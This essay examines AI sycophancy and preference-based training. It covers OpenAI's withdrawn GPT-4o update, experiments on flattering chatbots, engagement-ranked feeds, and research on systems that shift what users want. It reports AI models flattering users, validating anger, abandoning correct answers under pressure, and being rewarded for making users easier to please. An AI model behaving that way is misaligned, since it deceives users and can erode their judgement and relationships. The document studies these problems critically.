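Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the merits. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

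OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might be enough to push a model towards flattery, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the main training signal gives an honest answer 7 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training will favour it.

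OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company sided with the users, which it now says was the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

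This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI also doesn't say what its main signal was based on. If it was based partly on raters' comparisons, then one measure of preference had been limiting the effects of another's faults. User feedback also was one of the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem, two days after the release. The episode is therefore a strong reason not to train on thumbs ratings or trust a short trial, but a weak argument against training on preferences in general.

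### Experiments on flattery

The best-known experiments on how people respond to flattery from AI are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51%.

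They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title).

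People who had talked to the agreeable version rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Telling them that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

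Cheng and colleagues assigned the models' verdicts at random, so the facts of the 800 private conflicts can't explain why participants' opinions shifted. Some participants may still have been right to feel vindicated, since nobody knows who was at fault.

The comparison had no neutral version, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They left one out because people in their tests often took neutral replies as support. So the 9% difference may reflect how much people dislike being condemned as well as how much they like being flattered.

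Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral version that had the same instructions on tone but presented several points of view without taking sides. Across five studies with 3,075 people, they found that flattery still had some appeal. For example, among 391 participants who discussed a personal problem with one version or the other, those who got the sycophantic one felt it gave them more emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but not better information.

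In an additional study with 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, after one conversation with the sycophantic version than after one with the neutral version. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the large effects in their experiments came from the disapproving model making people more contrite.

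The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of an AI, or were in a control group that didn't use one. Those who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered this measure only as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, people were rating each conversation highly while something else they cared about got slightly worse.

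In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured the accuracy of four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one version to be objective and two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral exam questions, but their accuracy fell by very different amounts when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer. The table also shows how much each version's feedback improved people's emails, on a scale from 0 to 5.

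| Version | Correct after pressure | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of an AI model. The versions included an objective one, two sycophantic ones and one with no special instructions. Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version also scored lower on satisfaction than each of the others. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the model with no special instructions, which was already fairly agreeable. On a set of two-choice questions, that model gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72% of the time.

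Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they didn't show that anyone prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

Their other study is close to the writer's case, and it supports critics of preferences less than they might hope. 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised them. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, although people who had the objective version added about twice as many words as those who had the mildly sycophantic one. A complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task for criticism to help much, and a short story might be different. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a less pleasant answer is more useful.

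All these researchers varied a model's instructions, not its training. Connecting their results with training also requires evidence that the data developers use favours flattery. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people comparing answers can favour those that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful.

Together, these findings are good evidence against training a model on how people feel about an answer just after reading it. They don't count against informed preferences, because people who wanted an outside opinion on a quarrel didn't know that the model's verdict was fixed in advance.

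### What a feed selects and what its users want

This problem is older than AI assistants. For years, social media companies have ranked posts by predicting which ones people will click on, share or reply to, which treats engagement as a revealed preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of ranking with what users say they want.

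Researchers recruited about 800 Twitter users in early 2023. For each user, they collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest and the newest posts from accounts that person followed. The participants then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The algorithm selected more posts that expressed anger or attacked people on the other side of politics, and users said its choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. They didn't prefer the political posts it picked. Across all posts, though, they liked its selection slightly more than the newest posts, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. It failed mainly for political posts, which can hold someone's attention by annoying them.

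Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the ranking followed users' answers instead. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but may also have had more posts that users already agreed with, since people tend to say they want those. The audit is therefore evidence for asking people what they want rather than relying on revealed preferences, though their answers are also biased. A user who values understanding her opponents might get little help from either ranking.

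### Whether more careful feedback narrows the gap

If quick reactions are the problem, developers could ask better questions or give people more time. There is some evidence that the question matters. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which tested a questionnaire about flattery, found that people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots designed not to be, a very large difference for a psychological experiment. Yet in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people used terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic model as for the disapproving one. People can evidently recognise flattery when a researcher asks about it, but may not think of it when asked only how good an answer was. Developers could easily add a question about flattery.

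However, people can recognise flattery without minding it. In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions in random order, without labels, and then choose one to continue with. Participants could therefore compare the styles directly, which a rater who sees only one answer can't do. Even so, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

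These choices are harder to dismiss than a click late at night. People value feeling understood, and those who chose the sycophantic version could explain why. But they hadn't used it for three weeks and didn't know how it might affect their friendships, so the study doesn't show what they would choose with that information. In another of the studies, people said before trying anything that emotional support from an AI mattered much less to them than support from someone close.

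More careful feedback would probably narrow the gap but not close it. None of these experiments compared a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on considered ratings, which would test this directly.

### One model for people who want different things

Even well-considered ratings can mislead a developer who combines them into a single score. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied answers from an existing survey, PRISM, in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words.

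Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness and care came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. About 18% said they didn't want an AI to influence them or take sides.

Respondents also agreed less about truth than it appears. Some wanted facts from experts and reliable sources. Others wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness was suppressing. An answer about vaccines that satisfied one respondent could strike another as propaganda. In one of the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

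People disagreed about how human an AI should seem. Of the 15% who mentioned it, 57% wanted a human-like manner, 33% rejected one and the rest had mixed feelings. If those with a definite view compared a chatty answer with a plain one and voted accordingly, the chatty answer would win 63% of the time, and its reward under the Bradley–Terry formula would be about 0.55 higher. A model trained to maximise that reward would be chatty with everybody, including the people who had called such behaviour "very creepy".

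Many respondents also attached conditions, such as wanting one thing by default and another on request, or different behaviour with children. People can't express these conditions by choosing between two answers.

The study's respondents gave the first things that came to mind, so the half who didn't mention truth may have taken it for granted. All of them were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few were from the Global South. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

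Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models. Only 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Twice, a user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate how someone can want the truth and still fail to recognise it.

This is an objection to averaging preferences, not to preferences themselves, since the written answers are also stated preferences, and more detailed than any click. A preferentist who gave each user a separate model could accept every finding in the study, but she would still have to decide what to do about users who want no safeguards at all.

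### Systems that change what people want

Russell raised the problem that a system rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy. It can do this without intending to manipulate anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happens to earn more reward. Better questions and separate models would not solve this problem.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. The basic assistance game describes what a person wants by a parameter θ that never changes. In their model θ can change, and the system's actions affect how. If the world is in state s, the person's preferences are θ and the system takes action a, then the chance of each new state s′ and new set of preferences θ′ is

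T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A system that maximises a person's satisfaction over time adds up the reward R_θ(s, a), using the preferences θ that the person has at each moment. It therefore has an incentive to choose actions that shift those preferences toward ones that give higher rewards.

Suppose the writer has ten sessions with her assistant. At the start, honest notes give her 5 units of satisfaction per session and praise gives her 3, because she wants to improve. After two sessions of only praise, she lowers her ambitions. From then on, praise gives her 9 and notes would give her 2. The totals depend on whether one judges the sessions by her original preferences or her changed ones.

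| Judged by | Ten sessions of notes | Ten sessions of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at the time of each session | 50 | 78 |
| Her preferences at the start | 50 | 30 |
| The preferences she ends up with | 50 | 90 |

An assistant that maximises a user's satisfaction at each moment will praise her until praise is all she wants. This happens even if it measures her satisfaction perfectly, so the objection is to the target rather than the measurement.

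Judging by her starting preferences blocks the manipulation here, but it can also block good changes. The notes might teach her to love spare prose that she now finds dull, which would be a loss by her present taste. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets for a system whose users' preferences can change. They found that each either rewards some kinds of undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

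The strength of the incentive depends on how the model is trained. If a developer rewards each answer separately, using a rating given on the spot, the model gets no reward for making people easier to please later. The incentive appears when developers reward whole conversations or return visits. It can also arise when they choose between versions of a model based on which one people keep using, even if nobody trained either version to keep people using it.

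The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some idea of the changes such a test might pick up. People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the AI, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The gap between their inclination to take a problem to friends and family and their inclination to take it to the AI also narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral group. The researchers weren't rewarding the model for these changes, but a company would be if it chose its models by how much people wanted to come back.

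Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that developers should aim to govern how AI changes people's preferences, instead of treating them as fixed. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants, through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is, to her broadest values. An assistant that gave the writer a taste for shorter sentences would change a preference near the surface, while one that talked her out of her ambition would change a much deeper one. Among other conditions, they want these changes to be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection.

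The proposal identifies the right problem, but it is an untested framework, and its conditions are less neutral than they look. By the tenth session, the writer may sincerely approve of having relaxed about her work, and her preferences may be coherent. Anyone who says the assistant wronged her has to explain why praise was an improper way to change her mind when a good teacher's influence would have been proper. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already make such distinctions, for example when they try to make children fair-minded or help smokers stop wanting cigarettes. In those cases, people rely on a view about which preferences are worth having.

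## Using preferences as evidence of values

An AI system can use people's preferences as evidence of what they value without making it a goal to satisfy those preferences. For example, if a writer chooses praise for her short story, that choice is evidence of what she wants from her writing.

The view that preferences are evidence of values comes from economics. Governments often judge a policy's benefits by what people would pay for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that this seems to rest on a mistaken theory of well-being, because people can prefer what is worse for them. They still defend the practice, arguing that it doesn't need a theory of well-being. In their view, people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are fairly good judges of what serves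 those interests. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, sees little reason to satisfy preferences that aren't good evidence of this.

### When a preference is good evidence

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, breaks Hausman's account into three conditions. A person's choice is evidence of what is good for her if:

- she has true beliefs about her options
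- she is a competent judge of what is good for her
- she is choosing with her own good in mind.

Someone who drinks poisoned water because she thinks it is clean fails the first condition. A smoker who knows she would be better off quitting, but lights a cigarette out of weakness of will, fails the third. So does a man in one of Hersch's examples who knowingly drinks the poisoned water because nothing else will convince the authorities that millions of people are about to drink it.

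That man's choice is very poor evidence about his welfare, but it is strong evidence about his values. A designer who wants to learn what people value should therefore change the third condition. It should require people to be acting on something they consider worth doing, and not merely on a habit, a fear or a craving, but it needn't require them to be choosing for their own good. The man who drinks the water and the volunteer who sorts tins at the food bank both meet this revised condition, though the smoker still doesn't.

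To check these conditions, an observer needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman wants to avoid relying on a philosophical theory of this, so he appeals to platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. But platitudes settle only the obvious cases, where nobody needed to study people's choices. Hersch therefore suggests using them instead to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well. An observer can then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies.

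AI developers could similarly find the kinds of request where users' ratings agree with obvious standards of a good answer, and rely more heavily on ratings for those requests. Ratings would probably agree with such standards for three-line summaries, but might not for comments on someone's first novel.

Hersch's main objection is that other measures of well-being can meet equivalent conditions, and the account gives no reason to favour preferences when the measures disagree. In Redelmeier and Kahneman's study of colonoscopies, patients' later preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure had lasted (0.03), but a much stronger one with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more pain in total, as long as it ends gently. The longer procedure is then better for them as measured by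 their preferences but worse as measured by their moment-by-moment pain, and no platitude gives a reason to trust one measure over the other.

A developer faces the same problem if the writer gives every session a thumbs-up while her unaided drafts get no better. Hersch thinks policy-makers in this position must adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or stop trying to promote well-being.

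In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) uses similar points to defend the rival view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. He argues that the evidential account is hard to apply without a theory of welfare, and that it covers few situations, since Hausman himself accepts that people often fail to meet all the conditions together. Both criticisms are fair, but the first also applies to Fumagalli's own view, because he concedes that working out a person's informed preferences usually depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare.

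### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A machine might seem able to avoid such assumptions by watching people for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she gets from wanting to acting, including all her mistakes. They call the first her reward function, R, and the second her planner, p. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

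p(R) = π

Inferring values from preferences requires working out two unknowns from one observation. For example, if a woman in a café orders cake when she could have had salad, at least three explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | Takes what she wants most | Cake |
| Perverse salad-lover | Salad | Takes what she wants least | Cake |
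| Weak-willed dieter | Salad, all things considered | Gives in to whatever is in front of her | Cake |

An assistant ordering her lunch should choose cake if she loves cake, and salad if either of the other two explanations is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. Their one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the wants and produce the behaviour regardless. Watching the woman in more cafés won't help identify her wants, since the proof already assumes that the machine can predict everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A wrong guess could also lead to a much worse result for her. Whatever a machine does without being able to identify her wants, she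 might have wants for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann find two problems with the obvious reply, which is that a sensible machine would reject the perverse salad-lover as a silly explanation and choose the simplest account of her behaviour. They test this use of Occam's razor by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

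One problem with inferring goals from behavior is that any explanation has an opposite that is almost as simple. Someone who eats cake may want cake and act on that want, or want salad and act against it. A programmer can turn a model of the first person into a model of the second by reversing both what the person wants and how the person acts on it, which takes very little code. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

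The other problem is that some of the simplest explanations are empty. For example, the woman may want nothing and just happen to behave as she does, or she may be doing exactly what she most wants to do at each moment. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, and no complete explanation can be much shorter than that. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details of her biases. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it, and their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

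People nonetheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine needs such "normative assumptions" too. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so the assumptions are only partly shared.

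One such assumption is that people generally take the means to their ends. This is a formal standard, and it rules out the perverse salad-lover. Applied strictly, it also rules out the dieter, but only by assuming that nobody is weak-willed. A machine that allows for weakness of will needs a way to recognise it. It might give more weight to the woman's New Year's resolution than to her order, or treat her later regret as a sign that she made a mistake. Both ideas are sensible, but the machine couldn't have learned either just by watching her, because making a resolution and showing regret are also behaviour that it has to interpret.

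Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption. Because it treats mistakes as random, a machine that uses it will conclude that a dieter who gives in and eats cake every day has a strong preference for eating cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss alternatives. Programmers could give the machine a list of known human biases, but they might leave out important ones. The machine could instead learn people's biases along with their preferences, but then it needs some limit on the kinds of error people can make, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This is more realistic than assuming that errors are random, but it is still an assumption about rationality.

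A preferentist also needs such an assumption. Russell's machine is supposed to learn from people's behaviour how they rank whole lives, but it can't do so until somebody specifies which behaviour counts as a mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose the writer has again chosen praise of a draft over criticism, and the assistant has to decide which to offer next time. Before she chose, the designer assigned a probability of 0.7 to her mainly wanting to improve and 0.3 to her mainly wanting comfort. He thinks that someone who wants comfort would choose praise 90% of the time, and that someone who wants to improve would still choose it 60% of the time, because criticism is unpleasant. The 60% figure is his assumption about how irrational people are.

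By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she wants to improve, given that she chose praise, is

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61.

Her choice has lowered the probability only slightly from 0.7. To decide what to do, the assistant also needs to know how much good or harm each response would do her. The table gives the designer's figures, along with the expected value of each response if he had started from 0.7 or from 0.2.

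| Response | If she wants to improve | If she wants comfort | Expected value, starting from 0.7 | Expected value, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 10 | −4 | 4.5 | −2.0 |
| Praise | −5 | 6 | −0.7 | 4.4 |

If the designer starts from 0.7, criticism is worth 0.61 × 10 − 0.39 × 4, or about 4.5, while praise is worth −0.7. A designer who starts from 0.2 and sees the same click ends up with a probability of only 0.14 that she wants to improve, so praise is worth 4.4 and criticism −2.0. With these payoffs, the better response depends on the probability the designer assumed before seeing her choose anything. The assistant should criticise if that probability was above one half and praise if it was below.

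His other assumptions matter too. Suppose he keeps the starting figure of 0.7 but thinks that people who want to improve choose praise only 10% of the time. The probability that she wants to improve falls to 0.21, and praise scores higher, at 3.7 to −1.1. If he instead keeps the 60% figure but decides that unwanted criticism does five times as much harm (−20 instead of −4), praise again scores higher, at −0.7 to −1.7.

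Developers can replace some of these guesses with evidence. They could ask new users what they want from the assistant, which would help them estimate the starting figure. To estimate how often people who want to improve choose praise anyway, they could ask people to choose in the evening and again the next morning, although someone would still have to decide which choice was the mistake. The payoffs are the hardest to check, because no experiment can show how many discouraged hobbyists one better writer is worth.

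### What developers have written down

Some AI companies now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these contain the same kind of assumptions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, summarises the document's main parts, which give users' preferences different roles.

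The most deferential part lets users and developers fully customise the model's behaviour within limits that OpenAI sets for its whole platform, so inside those limits a user's request decides what the model does. OpenAI also wants the model to avoid steering people in pursuit of an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. This protects their autonomy in a different way, because an assistant that always agreed with them would do little to help them decide well.

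Another part is close to the evidential view. OpenAI wants the model to work to understand a user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback "when appropriate". Here a request is evidence of the user's goals, and the model may tell her things she would rather not hear. But somebody has to decide when criticism is appropriate, and in the writer's case that decision depends on the same assumptions as in the worked example.

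The platform's limits openly override preferences. They include precautions against helping people cause harm, which apply however much a user wants the help. The document also sets basic standards of competence, such as factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether someone likes the answer.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI wanted future models to act like "a firm sounding board", and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". If this is only a default, the writer can presumably switch it off and so override OpenAI's view of what would help her, but she can't if it is one of the platform's limits.

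Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for its model, Claude, to read. The company discusses Claude in words it says people normally reserve for humans, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. These are thick concepts, and a user's ranking of two answers doesn't determine which is wiser. A standard based on such concepts therefore gives an assistant grounds to do something other than what a user would rate highest. It also leaves more to the model's judgement than a rule about who may customise what, so users may find it harder to predict when the model will defer to them. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

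Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic says Claude might not always live up to the constitution's ideals, and promises to be open about the differences. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already written down its aim of reducing flattery when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered people.

### Second-guessing the user

A preferentist will object that the evidential view lets an assistant explain away any choice its designers dislike. Suppose the designer in the worked example is 99% sure that people who show their drafts to an assistant want to improve. If the assistant treats each choice as independent evidence, it will keep offering criticism until the writer has chosen praise 13 times in a row. With the original figure of 70%, it would stop after four. A writer in this position would feel that nobody was listening, even though every step of the calculation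 is correct.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* makes a related criticism of economists who correct people's preferences for psychological errors. It argues that their method depends on a psychologically and philosophically doubtful model in which every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences. An assistant that overrode the writer on behalf of this inner agent would be relying on preferences that nobody has observed. Fumagalli replies that economists can correct preferences without supposing that an inner agent exists, because they can state directly what information and consistency a preference needs.

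His example is an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as clearly better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with something irrelevant, such as how a question is worded, they treat the matter as undecided unless she has made a demonstrable mistake. In Bernheim's later work, a choice is a mistake if she misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen differently had she understood them. If the writer picks praise at midnight and criticism in the morning, neither choice counts as the real one under this approach. If she picks the praise because she thinks a magazine editor wrote it, and the page shows otherwise, her choice is a mistake.

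This is a good limit on second-guessing, but an assistant sometimes has to go past it, because it has to say something about the draft even when the evidence is mixed. Sparks and Wright also point out that people's deepest aims are usually vague. Someone may want professional success without being sure what that would involve, so anyone helping her has to interpret what she wants.

The assistant can ask the writer what she wants. In the worked example, the best expected value it can get without asking is 4.5. If her answer were always accurate, the assistant could criticise when she wants to improve and praise when she wants comfort, for an expected value of 0.61 × 10 + 0.39 × 6, or about 8.4. If her answer were wrong one time in ten, the expected value would still be about 7.1. But her answer is also behaviour, and to use it the assistant must assume that people usually know and say what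 they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with minor things such as the order of questions. Frequent questions are also a nuisance, so the assistant should ask only when the answer would change what it does.

The assistant can also explain why it answered as it did. If it includes criticism because the writer once mentioned sending her stories to magazines, it can say so, and she can reply that this one is a birthday present for her sister. Her reply corrects the designer's assumption with a fact he couldn't have known. An explanation helps less when the assumption comes from the model's training, because the assistant may not be able to report its reasons accurately.

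Finally, the writer should be able to overrule the assistant. If she says that she only wants to hear what works in the story, the assistant should treat this as a decision and leave the criticism out, because she has authority over her own life. An assistant that used only the evidential view would treat her statement as one more observation and might decide that other evidence outweighed it. Her authority is a separate principle from the evidential view, and it limits what an assistant may do with its conclusions about her.

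Overruling protects her only if she notices there is something to overrule. Most people never change a default setting, so most users will get whatever level of criticism the company chooses for its assistant. Developers could at least check that the control works by having testers ask for no criticism and counting how often it returns over the next 20 drafts.
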